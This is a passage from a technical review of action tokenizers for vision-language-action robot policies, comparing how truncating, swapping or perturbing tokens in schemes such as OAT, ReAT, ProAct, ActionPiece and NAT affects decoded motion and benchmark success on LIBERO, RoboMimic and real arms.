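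Much of this difference probably comes from how much precision each task requires. In RoboMimic, the policy lifted the cube in 89.6% of trials with one token, compared with 99.2% with all eight. For fitting the square nut over its peg, the rates were 6.4% and 39.2%. Chen and colleagues found very different tolerance for added noise on the same two tasks.

Which tokens matter also depends on the benchmark. On LIBERO, the second token added 28.1 points, and the third and fourth together added 6.6. On RoboMimic, the second token added 1.7 points, and the next two together added 12.8. In the instructions published with their code, Liu and colleagues train LIBERO's tokenizer on LIBERO data alone, so the second token probably encodes different things on different benchmarks.

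Its importance can also vary between chunks. For one example movement, *Ordered Action Tokenization* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports squared errors of 0.592, 0.446, 0.038 and 0.009 with one, two, four and eight tokens. The second token removed a quarter of the error, while the third and fourth together removed over 90% of what was left. The follow-up's averages for LIBERO fall much more evenly, roughly halving each time the number of tokens doubles.

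At the lengths used in training, the lower success rates seem to reflect missing information rather than damage from the masks. Liu and colleagues built separate tokenizers with only one, two or four tokens for the same 32-step chunk. Policies trained on these succeeded in 6.4%, 26.6% and 37.7% of LIBERO trials, compared with 11.7%, 39.8% and 46.4% for the truncated strings. If the masks had been misleading the decoder, the tokenizers designed for each length should have done better.

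#### When the tail does harm

On one LIBERO task, placing a book in a caddy, the success rate rose from 26.8% with one token to 81.2% with two and 86.0% with four, then fell to 70.8% with all eight. The drop is about three standard errors, but this is the only one of the ten tasks on which four tokens beat eight, so it may be partly due to chance.

Dropping the late tokens could plausibly help when the policy predicts them badly, because the average movement that the masks produce may be better than a specific wrong one. The robot acts on the tokens that the policy predicts, which often differ from the encoding of the demonstrated movement. Success after truncation therefore depends both on how much useful information the late tokens can hold and on how well the policy predicts them. Truncating encoded demonstrations and replaying them would isolate the first factor.

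#### Near misses on the real arm

On the physical robot, Liu and colleagues observed that policies using fewer than four tokens often looked close to success but failed at the last, precise step, such as getting the ball fully into the cup. The movements also became smoother with more tokens. Liu and colleagues take this as direct support for the idea that early tokens hold the coarse movement and later ones the fine corrections.

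The counts fit that account. The policy succeeded 3 times in 20 with one token and 16 times with eight, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain, although chance could explain the difference between 13 and 16. The near misses are weaker evidence, partly because Liu and colleagues do not report how many there were. Manipulation policies also commonly fail at precision, so a near miss does not show that a token is missing. When Zhan and colleagues had an OAT policy stack buckets with all eight tokens, one of its typical failures was to grasp the bucket properly and then misalign it during placement.

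### What nested dropout contributes

The last row of the table is for a version of OAT trained without nested dropout but otherwise identical, so its tokens have no trained order of importance. With all eight tokens, it did worse than the ordered version on every benchmark, by 21 points on LIBERO. It even did worse than the ordered version did with only four tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that order makes the tokens easier for an autoregressive policy to predict, since each prediction builds on the most important information so far.

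Nested dropout clearly helps OAT, but the benefit looks less general in other comparisons, where an unordered code can also work well. QueST, a learned tokenizer that also uses eight tokens but has no nested dropout, reached 48.2% on LIBERO in the same tests, well above the unordered OAT. When Zhan and colleagues trained both tokenizers themselves, QueST beat the ordered OAT on LIBERO, 65.5% to 61.5%, though OAT did better on MetaWorld and slightly better on RoboCasa.

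The two papers' LIBERO figures for OAT are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues warn that their original code gave the policy its first camera image before the objects in the scene had settled. Zhan and colleagues let the scene settle first. The error in the original code should have affected the results for every number of tokens, so comparing figures within either paper is safer than comparing them across papers.

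### Larger policies and sixteen tokens

The July 2026 follow-up repeats the truncation tests with vision-language models of two and three billion parameters and strings of 16 tokens. With PaliGemma2, the larger model, the success rate across 40 LIBERO tasks was 28.2% with one token, 72.5% with two, 73.4% with four, 78.0% with eight and 79.7% with 16. Two tokens therefore gave 91% of the success rate with all 16. On RoboMimic, which now included a harder tool-hanging task, two tokens gave 29.0% and 16 gave 66.0%. The general pattern still holds at this scale, and it still depends on the task.

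How much the last tokens help may also depend on the policy. On RoboMimic, adding the last eight tokens raised PaliGemma2's success rate from 65.0% to 66.0%, but raised that of Qwen3VL, the smaller model, from 52.5% to 67.0%. Both models presumably used the same tokenizer, and therefore the same decoder for the late tokens. Each figure comes from 200 trials and has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the contrast is only suggestive.

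The first OAT paper says that any prefix decodes to a valid chunk, which is true in the sense that the decoder always returns 32 commands. In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues also qualify this claim, specifying that training covers only prefixes whose length is a power of two and that these typically decode more accurately than prefixes of the lengths in between.

### Tokens as corrections to a draft

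Residual Action Tokenization (ReAT), the tokenizer by Zhan and colleagues, handles a missing tail without any masks. It builds the string as a series of corrections to a draft of the movement. Write X for the demonstrated chunk and X₀ for the first draft, which is all zeros. For each token k from 1 to 8:

1. The software subtracts the current draft from the demonstration, which leaves the error Rₖ = X − Xₖ₋₁.
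2. The encoder turns that error into a single token.
3. The decoder takes the token, the current draft and the number k, and proposes a correction to all 32 commands.
4. The software applies the correction, which gives the next draft, Xₖ.

The error includes rounding and decoder mistakes from earlier rounds, so later tokens can correct them. For commands that move the gripper through space, the software uses running sums over the chunk so the encoder can detect small errors that build up over time. On the robot, there is no demonstration to compare with, so the policy predicts the tokens and the decoder applies them one after another, starting from zero.

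A ReAT token has no fixed movement of its own. The decoder computes the correction from the token and the draft together, so the same token can produce different corrections on different drafts. The last step adds a further dependence, because it keeps commands within their normal range. For a rotation command, the new value is

new = tanh(old + correction)

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the decoder proposes a correction of 0.5 in three different situations. A draft value of 0 becomes 0.46, a value of 0.8 becomes 0.86, and a value of −0.8 becomes −0.29. The command has changed by 0.46, 0.06 and 0.51. Even a correction of zero has an effect, since it turns 0.8 into 0.66. There is therefore no obvious neutral token to substitute for the one an experimenter wants to remove.

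A decode-only edit that replaces token 3 and keeps tokens 4 to 8 changes the errors in the draft, but the five later tokens still encode corrections for the old errors. The measured change therefore includes the effect of these mismatched corrections as well as the direct effect of the new token. Truncation avoids this problem because the draft after four tokens is the same whether or not four more follow.

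| Tokens kept | LIBERO | MetaWorld | RoboCasa | Bucket stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2 | 19.0 | 54.6 | 6/20 |
| 4 | 66.4 | 27.1 | 54.5 | 5/20 |
| 6 | 68.4 | 28.8 | 56.1 | 12/20 |
| 8 | 71.2 | 31.7 | 55.9 | 14/20 |

On RoboCasa, dropping six of the eight tokens made no measurable difference. On LIBERO, the third and fourth tokens together added 30 points, and the last four added fewer than five. On the real robot, the third and fourth added nothing, and the clearest gain came with the fifth and sixth. With only 20 trials per row, though, chance could have strongly affected the real-robot results.

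### The same success, a different tail

Zhan and colleagues also removed parts of ReAT one at a time and retrained the tokenizer and policy each time. The table gives success rates on LIBERO in percent.

| Tokens kept | Complete ReAT | No feedback | Trained on full length only | No running sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.20 | 25.32 | 0.04 | 33.68 |
| 4 | 66.40 | 51.32 | 1.76 | 55.88 |
| 6 | 68.44 | 58.72 | 8.52 | 55.44 |
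| 8 | 71.16 | 60.24 | 70.80 | 56.84 |

Without feedback, the encoder turns the demonstration into all eight tokens in one pass and never computes the remaining error, though the decoder still works from a draft. Success fell at every length, so ReAT benefits from encoding the actual error as well as from decoding in steps. The running sums matter about as much as feedback at full length. However, adding them to OAT raised its success only from 61.5% to 62.6%, so they do not explain ReAT's lead over OAT.

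The column for full-length training is the most informative about truncation as a method. ReAT normally trains on prefixes of every length from one to eight, with equal probability, and penalizes any token that makes the draft worse. In full-length training, the loss depended only on the final draft. The resulting policy did nearly as well as the complete one when it used all eight tokens, but with two tokens it succeeded in only 0.04% of episodes, or one in 2,500.

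The last two tokens raise success from 8.52% to 70.80% in this column, but add only 2.7 points in the complete version. Both policies do the same tasks equally well with strings of the same length, so the gap cannot reflect what the tasks require. It probably arises because, when only the final draft counts, the earlier drafts do not have to resemble usable movements, and the last tokens complete a calculation whose intermediate results are meaningless.

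### Six tokens worse than four

OAT is an even clearer case because the tokenizer and policy stay the same and only the number of tokens changes. In Zhan and colleagues' LIBERO tests, OAT succeeded in 33.80% of episodes with two tokens, 50.96% with four, 24.12% with six and 61.48% with eight.

Six tokens give the decoder a combination that never occurred in training. Training covered prefixes of one, two, four and eight tokens, so positions 5 to 8 were either all masked or all filled, never two real tokens followed by two masks. Missing information cannot explain the dip, because a six-token string contains the whole four-token string, and a decoder that ignored the two extra tokens would do as well as with four.

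Dropping tokens 7 and 8 causes a loss of 37 points, but dropping tokens 5 to 8 causes a loss of only 10.5. Testing only six and eight tokens would therefore overstate how much tokens 7 and 8 contribute. In Li and Janson's terms, most of the six-token loss comes from spoofing (giving the model misleading input) rather than deletion (removing information it needs).

The dip did not appear on the other benchmarks. Six tokens gave 26.7% on MetaWorld and 53.9% on RoboCasa, in line with the results for four and eight. An untrained mask pattern is therefore not always harmful, and when it will be cannot be predicted from the benchmark averages. An easy check is to encode held-out demonstrations, decode them at each length and compare the errors. If adding a token increases the average error, the decoder is mishandling that length.

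### Why a tail is not a sum of tokens

Even at lengths that training covers, truncation measures the combined effect of all the tokens it removes. Suppose a placement needs one correction from token 5 and a different one from token 6. Dropping either token then makes the placement fail. If both tokens instead contain the same correction, dropping only one has no effect. Truncating after token 4 makes the placement fail in both cases.

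Late tokens do seem to depend on one another in practice. In the 16-token version of OAT, each register draws on all the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues had PaliGemma2 generate these tokens in five blocks of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8, which kept tokens in the same block from depending on each other. Success on LIBERO fell from 79.7% to 66.3%, even though all 16 tokens were present. With a tokenizer trained on the same blocks, so that registers within a block did not draw on each other, success reached 80.8%.

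Only the first two of OAT's trained lengths differ by a single token, so the 28.1 points that the second token added on LIBERO are the closest these tests come to a one-token result. This gain is the effect of adding token 2 when tokens 3 to 8 are missing, which may differ from the effect of removing it from a full string. ReAT is trained on every length, so one could measure each token the same way, but Zhan and colleagues report results only for even numbers of tokens.

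The coarse-to-fine order also comes from the training method. Late tokens hold fine detail in OAT because nested dropout trains the encoder to put it there. Other tokenizers put different information in their late tokens. *NAT* (2026) calls a tokenizer streaming if each prefix of the string fixes the first commands of the chunk and later tokens leave those commands unchanged. Truncating such a string removes the end of the movement and leaves the beginning in full detail. Binning fits this definition, so a robot that replans halfway through a chunk loses nothing if the second half of its binned string is missing.

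Masking one token in the middle of an OAT string would go further outside the decoder's training than the six-token test did. A tokenizer could instead be trained with random individual positions masked, so that the decoder learned to work with any one of them missing. This would allow a fair test of single tokens. But if every position were equally likely to be kept, the loss would no longer favour putting the important information first, so the test would be of a different code from OAT's.

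## Replacing tokens with plausible alternatives

When a policy predicts a wrong token, the decoder receives a different real token instead of a mask. A policy's ordinary mistakes therefore provide many replacements that the policy gave a high probability. Some researchers also swap tokens deliberately while training a tokenizer, choosing replacements whose vectors are close to the original's in the codebook, the list of vectors that the tokens stand for.

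A replacement token can be plausible because the policy gives it a high probability or because it is close to the original token in the codebook, and a token may meet only one of these criteria. For example, if half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy may give similar probabilities to two tokens that are far apart in the codebook.

Chen and colleagues studied both kinds of replacement using 22 learned tokenizers. On single-arm tasks, each tokenizer turned eight steps of seven commands into eight tokens from a vocabulary of 128. The tokenizers differ in how they turn tokens into input for the decoder, so the same swap does different things in each:

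- In vector quantization (VQ), each token selects one vector from a learned codebook, so a swap replaces one of eight vectors. Finite scalar quantization (FSQ), which OAT also uses, is similar but takes its vectors from a fixed grid.
- In residual quantization (RVQ, or NRVQ in a normalized version), the first token selects a vector close to the encoder's output, and each later token selects one for the error that remains. The decoder receives the sum, so a swap shifts its input by the difference between the new vector and the old one.
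- QinCo is a residual method that computes each codebook from the tokens before it. Swapping an early token therefore also changes which vectors the later tokens stand for.

### Almost every prediction contains a replacement

Chen and colleagues ran policies on held-out RoboMimic observations, always taking the most probable token, and compared each string with the encoding of the demonstrated action. At least 96.2% of the strings differed from their targets. (This leaves out two cases in which the tokenizer had collapsed the whole training set into two strings.)

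The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a string counts as a mismatch if even one of its eight tokens is wrong. In a related set of policies, the median share of correct tokens was about 41%, even when they were given the correct earlier tokens. If errors were independent, a policy with that accuracy would get all eight tokens right in fewer than one in a thousand strings. Yet policies trained on single tasks with these tokenizers succeeded in 63.8% of episodes on average. Most mismatches must therefore decode to usable motion, or at least to errors that the robot can correct when it replans.

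Chen and colleagues tested whether strings from the training data are safer than new ones by blocking any token that would take the string outside the set of encoded demonstrations. This constraint forces the policy to output a string that the tokenizer produced from a real movement, whereas FAST's length constraint only ensures that a string decodes.

The restriction increased the action error in 64 of 66 combinations of tokenizer and task and changed nothing in the other two, which were the collapsed cases. The mean absolute error per command rose by 0.030 on Can, 0.023 on Lift and 0.034 on Square. These are large increases, since compression alone causes an error of about 0.025 for chunks of this length, and Chen and colleagues put the tolerable level on RoboMimic at about 0.04. Success fell in 53 combinations and rose in 11, with average drops of 19.7 percentage points on Can, 14.7 on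 Lift and 17.6 on Square.

The size of the dataset may explain this. RoboMimic's training data contains about 180,000 distinct chunks, but there are about 2.1 million possible three-token openings. After the first few tokens, often only one or two training strings still match, so the restriction determines the remaining tokens and the policy has to finish its movement with the end of a different one. Real strings are not spread evenly over these openings, so the policy may keep some choice for longer than these counts imply.

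A test with binned tokens supports the same conclusion. The policy predicted only the first eight of 56 tokens, and the software filled in the other 48 from the closest match in the training data. When the robot executed four steps, average success fell to 51.0%, from 67.7% when the policy predicted all 56 tokens. When it executed all eight steps, average success fell from 68.6% to 28.1%.

### What ordinary training leaves open

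Chen and colleagues split the error of a predicted string into three cases. Let A be the demonstrated action chunk.

In a match, the policy predicts the encoding of A exactly. The only error then comes from compression, which tokenizer training reduces directly.

In a benign mismatch, the policy predicts the encoding of another recorded action, A′, that would also work in the same situation. The decoded chunk then differs from the demonstrated action, A, by at most the compression error of A′ plus the distance between A′ and A. If those are 0.02 and 0.03, the difference is at most 0.05.

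Every other prediction is an uncontrolled mismatch, whether it encodes a recorded action far from A or is a string that never occurred in training. It is called uncontrolled because nothing guarantees that it will decode to a good movement, though it may still do so.

The formal result is a bound on the average error J:

J ≤ L(tokenizer) + c × L(policy) × M

L(tokenizer) is the average compression error, L(policy) is the policy's training loss for a whole string, and M is the average error of mismatched strings. The constant c is 1 for random sampling and 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, when the software always picks the most probable token.

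If the policy gives the whole target string a probability above one half, every target token must be the most probable one at its position, so the software outputs the target. A mismatch can therefore occur only when the target's probability is one half or less, which means a loss of at least ln 2. If the average loss is L, the share of observations with a loss that high is at most L/ln 2, which gives the second constant. For example, an average loss of 0.1 would limit mismatches to about 14% of predictions.

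In a comparison of 22 RoboMimic tokenizers, every validation loss was above 1, so the limit on mismatches exceeds 100% and doesn't help in practice.

The larger gap is M, which neither part of training limits. The tokenizer's loss depends only on how the decoder handles strings that the encoder produces, and the policy's loss does not involve the decoder. To prove that M has no bound, Chen and colleagues take any decoder and add a fixed shift to its output for every string absent from the encoded data. Both losses stay the same, but increasing the shift can make the error on unseen strings arbitrarily large. On a real robot, the error is finite only because the hardware or software limits the commands.

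Most decode-only edits to these tokenizers probably fall into this third case. Eight tokens from a vocabulary of 128 can form about 7 × 10¹⁶ strings, and the training data covers only about 180,000 of them, so changing one token will usually give a string that the encoder never produced from a demonstration. The decoded motion may still be reasonable because neural decoders tend to vary smoothly. Chen and colleagues suggest it may also help that the encoder's mapping to tokens shifts during training, so the decoder is also trained on strings that the finished encoder no longer produces.

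The decomposition measures distance from the demonstrated action, not how much an edit changes the motion. When a string already contains a mistake, an edit can change the motion a lot and still bring it closer to the demonstration.

### Training a decoder on swapped tokens

Token Perturbation, Chen and colleagues' remedy for harmful mismatches, gives the decoder practice with wrong tokens. On RoboMimic it works as follows:

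1. The encoder turns a batch of action chunks into token strings.
2. The software selects each string for perturbation with a probability of 10%.
3. In a selected string, it replaces each token with a random draw from the codes nearest to the encoder's output at that position. The list shrinks from 15 codes to 8 during training, and the probability of replacing a given token falls from 100% to 50%.
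4. The decoder has to reproduce the original chunk from the altered string.

Training redraws all eight tokens of a selected string at the start and about four at the end, far more than a single-token edit would change, though a draw can presumably return the original token. Training also adjusts both the encoder and the decoder, which affects how to interpret the results.

The table shows average RoboMimic success in percent without and with Token Perturbation, according to the number of steps the robot executed before replanning.

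| Quantizer | Tokenizers | Four steps, without | Four steps, with | Eight steps, without | Eight steps, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ | 2 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| RVQ | 6 | 71.2 | 75.3 | 69.0 | 73.6 |
| NRVQ | 4 | 68.4 | 73.1 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| FSQ | 2 | 76.2 | 77.9 | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| QinCo | 6 | 50.8 | 63.7 | 40.8 | 57.2 |
| All | 20 | 65.4 | 72.0 | 61.0 | 67.9 |

QinCo accounts for much of the overall gain. Without its six tokenizers, the average improvement would be about 4.0 points at four steps and 2.8 at eight. Training with wrong tokens probably helps QinCo most because one wrong early token changes the meaning of every token after it. The smaller differences are less certain. Chen and colleagues trained each tokenizer once, and when they retrained the policy for two tokenizers with ten random seeds, the standard deviation of success on Square was 4.3 to 5.8 points.

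#### The worst of many samples

Chen and colleagues also measured decoded errors, because success rates do not show whether the decoder handles mismatches better. For each held-out observation, they sampled up to 2,048 strings from the policy, ignored any that matched the target and recorded the largest error among the rest.

Adding Token Perturbation to ordinary training lowered this worst error by 0.0156 on average and in 48 of 60 combinations of tokenizer and task, though the worst error for RVQ rose slightly. The error of the most probable string fell by only 0.0046. One would expect the larger reduction in the worst case from a decoder that tolerates bad tokens.

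This comparison mixes the decoder's tolerance with changes in the policy's errors. A tokenizer trained with perturbations encodes the demonstrations differently, so the policy learns different token strings and makes different mistakes. Feeding matched one-token swaps to both decoders would separate the two effects.

For each token position, Chen and colleagues report how hard the token is to predict and how often the string up to that position is absent from the training data. The second rate cannot fall along the string, because any string with an unseen beginning is itself unseen. Neither result measures how much the motion changes when the token at one position is replaced.

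#### Fewer mismatches as well as milder ones

The full method, ProAct, combines Token Perturbation with Token Balance Regularization, which is meant to make mismatches rarer. Every tokenizer divides the possible actions into regions, and all actions in a region share a token. If an action lies close to a boundary, a tiny variation between two demonstrations gives it a different token, and the policy cannot predict from the camera images which token it will be. Token Balance Regularization evens out how quickly the encoder learns from strong and weak patterns in the commands. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, this removes sensitivity to noise faster and moves the boundaries further from typical actions. In experiments, it reduced the policy's prediction loss by 10% to 12.4%, depending on the task.

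With both components, RoboMimic success averaged 74.5% at four steps and 72.3% at eight. On a real arm, successes rose from 56 to 166 in 300 trials of stacking blocks and hanging cups. The real-arm test compares ordinary training with the full method, so the gain cannot be credited to Token Perturbation alone.

ProAct's tokenizers usually reproduced recorded motion less accurately. On RoboMimic, reconstruction error rose for 18 of the 20 tokenizers that had not collapsed, but success at four steps rose for 17 of the 20. Some loss of decoder precision was evidently worthwhile when almost every string the decoder received contained a mistake.

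### One swapped token, with continuation

The published experiment closest to a single-token edit comes from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ActionCodec*, which describes a predecessor of their ActionCodec2 tokenizer. They let a policy generate a string, shuffled the token at one position, had the policy continue from there, then decoded the string and measured its error. They repeated this edit with continuation for different positions.

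The three tokenizers compared differ in how their encoder slots, one per token, share information. In the simplest, each slot reads the action chunk directly and exchanges nothing with the others. In the second, all the slots exchange information. In the third, each slot can draw on earlier ones, as in OAT. The tokenizer with separate slots had the lowest error, which stayed fairly stable wherever the swap occurred. Policies using it also learned faster and succeeded more often on LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks with different goals.

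Dong and colleagues conclude that reducing the dependence between tokens makes a policy more robust to its own mistakes, at least for the designs they tested. That conclusion is reasonable, but the result has two possible explanations. The decoder may turn the wrong token into a smaller change in motion, or the policy may choose the remaining tokens better after a mistake. Decoding the same strings with only the shuffled token changed would distinguish the two explanations. The shuffled token also may not be one the policy would have chosen, so the result describes random errors better than plausible ones.

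All the slots read the same chunk, so tokens in separate slots could still record the same feature of it.

### Does a nearby code mean a nearby motion?

Token Perturbation treats codes that are close together as nearly interchangeable, but ordinary tokenizer training does not ensure that they are. Two neighbouring codes can decode to quite different movements if the decoder is sensitive to changes in the direction from one to the other. The method also picks neighbours by rank, so the 15 nearest codes may be very close in a crowded part of the codebook and far away in a sparse one.

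Chen and colleagues found that training with some replacements can reduce success. In one variant, they randomly rotated and reweighted the space before measuring distances, and chose new codes for every position. For eight tokenizers on the Can task at four executed steps, average success was 77.1% with ordinary training, 82.5% with Token Perturbation and 74.4% with the variant. The variant changed more than the definition of distance, so the drop cannot be attributed to distance alone.

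Choosing harder swaps did not improve on standard Token Perturbation either. Another variant generated eight altered strings for each chunk and trained on the one with the largest error. For the ten tokenizers in that test, success on Can was 83.3%, compared with 81.1% for ordinary training and 86.0% for standard Token Perturbation. Chen and colleagues suggest that a severe swap may turn a string into the code for a different action, and that forcing the decoder to return the original action anyway "could blur distinctions between actions".

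Dong and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether similar motions receive the same tokens. Their overlap rate is the share of tokens that neighbouring chunks have in common. They built tokenizers with rates of 26%, 40% and 70%, and policies trained faster with higher overlap. After 500 training steps, a policy using the 70% tokenizer succeeded in 33.4% of trials, compared with 8.2% for a basic learned tokenizer and 2% for FAST. High overlap means that a small change in motion usually leaves most tokens unchanged. Changing one token could still change the motion a lot, because the tokens that do change after a small motion change might be the ones with the largest effects.

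#### Preserving the order of distances

*ActionPiece* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether compression preserves the relationships between movements. If two demonstrations reach for cups a centimetre apart, each reconstructed reach could be accurate to within a centimetre, yet the difference between them could vanish or reverse.

Their measure, physical rank consistency (PRC), starts from a distance d between two chunks, which combines differences in position, rotation and gripper state, averaged over the steps. For each chunk Aᵢ, the software finds its 32 nearest neighbours Aⱼ in the original data. It then encodes and decodes everything, which gives reconstructions Âᵢ and Âⱼ, and compares the two sets of distances:

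PRC = average over i of ρ( d(Aᵢ, Aⱼ), d(Âᵢ, Âⱼ) ), with j running over the 32 neighbours

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both sets of distances are in the same order. With three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3, reconstructed distances of 10, 20 and 30 would still give a correlation of 1. If the nearest two neighbours swapped order, the correlation would drop to 0.5.

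The ActionPiece tokenizer has two extra training objectives that encourage this ordering. Both compare each chunk in a batch with one physically near chunk and one far chunk. Rank preservation penalizes the tokenizer unless the near chunk's internal representation is closer to the original chunk's than the far chunk's is, by a margin. Quantization regularization does the same for the encoder's probabilities of choosing each code. Lian and colleagues added these objectives to a standard residual tokenizer with 16 tokens per chunk and trained the same VLA on each version. LIBERO-Plus tests LIBERO policies under changes absent from training, such as new camera angles and lighting.

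| Tokenizer | PRC | LIBERO success (%) | LIBERO-Plus success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.902 | 90.9 | 60.4 |
| With quantization regularization | 0.916 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| With rank preservation | 0.947 | 93.8 | 65.4 |
| With both (ActionPiece) | 0.953 | 94.8 | 68.8 |

Success rises with PRC in this table, and across 55 evaluations PRC correlated more strongly with success than reconstruction accuracy did (rank correlations of 0.681 and 0.544). But other objectives also work. One that matched the change from one step to the next within each chunk gave the same 94.8% on LIBERO with a PRC of 0.924. Another pulled the codes of similar actions together. It lowered PRC to 0.889 and made reconstruction less accurate, yet raised success to 94.3% on LIBERO and 63.5% on LIBERO-Plus.

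PRC compares reconstructed actions and does not measure the effect of swapping a single token. Two neighbouring chunks might differ in one of their 16 tokens or in all of them, and the score would be the same if the reconstructed actions were the same. PRC also uses only strings that encode real actions, so it does not cover the unseen strings that most swaps create.

A direct test of whether neighbouring codes produce similar motions would be to encode a demonstration, replace one token with its nearest code, then its second nearest and so on, and decode each string. The correlation between code distance and the physical distance between decoded motions would show whether they do. Repeating this at each position would require only a trained tokenizer and recorded actions, and the same measure of physical distance could be used for every tokenizer.

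### Why a weak effect can be misleading

A decoder trained to absorb token changes will respond less when an experimenter changes a token. A simple calculation shows how this can happen without any loss of information. Suppose a token stands for a number x, the correct movement is also x, and the decoder outputs w × x. Without perturbations, the best weight w is 1. Now suppose that training adds random noise to the token in 10% of examples, and that the noise varies as much as x itself. With V as the variance of x, the average squared error is

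(1 − w)² × V + 0.1 × w² × V

which is smallest at w = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Changing the token now moves the output 9% less than before, although the clean token still determines the correct movement exactly.

The effect is much larger when two tokens carry the same number. Under ordinary training, any two weights that add up to 1 work equally well, including 1 and 0. If training adds independent noise to both tokens, equal weights of about 0.48 give the lowest error. Swapping either token then has about half the effect it would have if the decoder relied on that token alone. Each token still contains the full number, so a new decoder trained on either one could recover the movement.

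Real tokenizers are more complicated, partly because the encoder adapts too. Token Perturbation could work by making the decoder less sensitive, by spreading information over several tokens or by giving neighbouring codes similar meanings. Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with all three explanations. If neighbouring codes have similar meanings, swapping a token for a near neighbour would change the motion little, but swapping it for a distant code could still send the arm somewhere else. Testing both kinds of replacement would therefore help to distinguish the explanations.

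A large change in motion is also ambiguous evidence of how much information the original token carried. Ordinary training doesn't constrain a learned decoder's output for token strings it hasn't seen, so an edit can cause a violent movement even if the original token carried very little information.

If a swap moves the arm less with a ProAct tokenizer than with FAST, the difference may therefore come from how the decoder was trained rather than how much information the two tokens carry. FAST's decoder is a fixed formula, so training cannot make it less sensitive to a coefficient. To measure what a token carries, an experimenter could train new decoders on encoded demonstrations, one with that token missing and another with only that token available. In the two-token example, the first decoder would lose nothing, which by itself would suggest that the missing token was useless, but the second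 would recover the whole movement from that token.

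## Whether one token acts on one part of the motion

An edit is local if the decoded chunks before and after it differ in only a few time steps or a few command dimensions. The total size of the change doesn't show where in the chunk it falls, because an edit that changes one command a lot can have the same total as an edit that changes every command slightly.

To measure locality, subtract the original chunk from the edited one, which gives a difference Δ(t, d) for each step t and dimension d. Let e(t) be the sum of the squared differences at step t. The effective number of changed steps is

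N = (Σ e(t))² / Σ e(t)²

N, the effective number of changed steps, is 1 if the whole change falls in one step and 20 if it is spread evenly over 20 steps. Summing the squared changes over time instead of over dimensions gives the effective number of changed dimensions. In a 20-step chunk, both numbers are 1 when one binned token is edited. Changing one FAST coefficient adds a cosine wave to a single dimension, so the effective number of steps is 20 for frequency 0 and 13.3 for frequency 1.

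Locality differs from interpretability. A token is interpretable if a person who knows the old and new tokens can predict the change in motion. Raising FAST's frequency-0 coefficient for forward velocity makes the arm move forward faster throughout, which is easy to predict but not local. If someone renumbered a binned tokenizer's bins at random, each edit would still change one value, but nobody could predict the new value without a list of which number refers to which bin.

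A local change in the commands can also produce a widespread change in the path. If the commands are position increments and an edit adds 10 millimetres to step 5, the arm is 10 millimetres off at every later step. With the same kind of commands, an edit to FAST's frequency 1 changes almost every command but doesn't change where the arm ends. If the commands are target positions, the path follows them more closely, and after an edit to step 5 the arm heads back towards its original route at step 6.

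### Splines and action patches

A B-spline is a smooth curve made by adding overlapping bumps. A number called a control point sets the height of each bump. Each bump is zero outside a limited stretch of the curve, a property called local support. Dong and colleagues compare their tokenizer with BEAST, which Hongyi Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025. BEAST fits B-splines to a chunk and rounds the control points, arranged in time order, to discrete values.

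Changing control point i by Δc changes the command at step t by Δc × Bᵢ(t), where Bᵢ is that control point's bump. As with FAST's waves, the effect of an edit does not depend on the other control points. In a cubic spline, each bump spans four pieces of the curve. If each piece lasts three steps, raising a control point in the middle of the chunk by 0.3 raises the nearest command by 0.20, the commands one step away by 0.17, those two steps away by 0.11 and those three steps away by 0.05. The edit changes 11 steps in total, but the effective number of steps is 4.6.

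Greater compression leaves fewer control points, so each one affects a longer stretch of the motion. A cubic spline with ten control points usually has seven pieces, and changing a control point in the middle affects four of them, or four sevenths of the chunk. With seven control points there are only four pieces, so the same change affects the whole chunk. A spline token is therefore local only if the tokenizer uses enough control points.

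*FASTer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts the chunk into patches before encoding it. Each patch holds a few consecutive steps of one kind of command, such as gripper position or orientation. The encoder then compresses the patches further, so a token need not control a single patch. For a single arm and a 20-step chunk, the encoder produces seven vectors and encodes each as three tokens by residual quantization. All seven vectors belong to the same time position, so the layout does not tie any token to a particular part of the chunk.

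The arm also has seven command dimensions, but the decoder does not force each vector to control only one of them. An edit initially changes one of the seven vectors. The decoder then combines convolutions with a transformer that can use all seven vectors for every command, so one edit could change all 140 values in the chunk.

Some indirect evidence suggests that one token acts on one part of the motion. Liu and colleagues argue that codes for different dimensions depend only weakly on each other, and they had the policy predict seven tokens at once. It succeeded on 96.7% of LIBERO trials, compared with 95.5% when it predicted one token at a time. This result concerns how well the policy can predict tokens separately, and the decoder could still mix them when it computes the motion. They don't report a test that would settle the question, which is to change each of the 21 tokens in encoded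 demonstrations and compute the effective number of dimensions.

### NAT fixes early commands first

Two tokenizers from November 2026, NAT and ActionCodec2, limit in advance which commands a token can change. Both are streaming tokenizers, so the robot can start moving before the policy has finished generating the token string.

The version of NAT used in VLAs turns 32 steps of up to seven commands each into 14 tokens. Its encoder summarizes each group of eight steps as one vector, then rounds the vectors in four stages. The first stage produces one coarse token for every two groups. Each later stage produces one token per group to encode what the earlier stages left out. The software sorts the tokens by time, so the first group needs tokens 1 to 4, and the second needs token 1 and the next three, tokens 5 to 7.

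The decoder is causal, which here means that the commands for a group depend only on the vectors for that group and earlier ones. Its convolutions and attention never look ahead, and it normalizes each vector separately so that no information leaks back from later groups. This gives each token a fixed range:

| Edited token | Commands it can change | Commands it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1–32 | none |
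| 5–7 | 9–32 | 1–8 |
| 8–11 | 17–32 | 1–16 |
| 12–14 | 25–32 | 1–24 |

Once the policy has generated four tokens, later tokens cannot change the first eight commands. This follows from the decoder's structure, so it holds even for token strings that never occurred in training. An edit to an early token can still affect later commands, because the decoder uses earlier groups when it computes later ones. For example, editing token 2 can change command 32 even if every later token stays the same.

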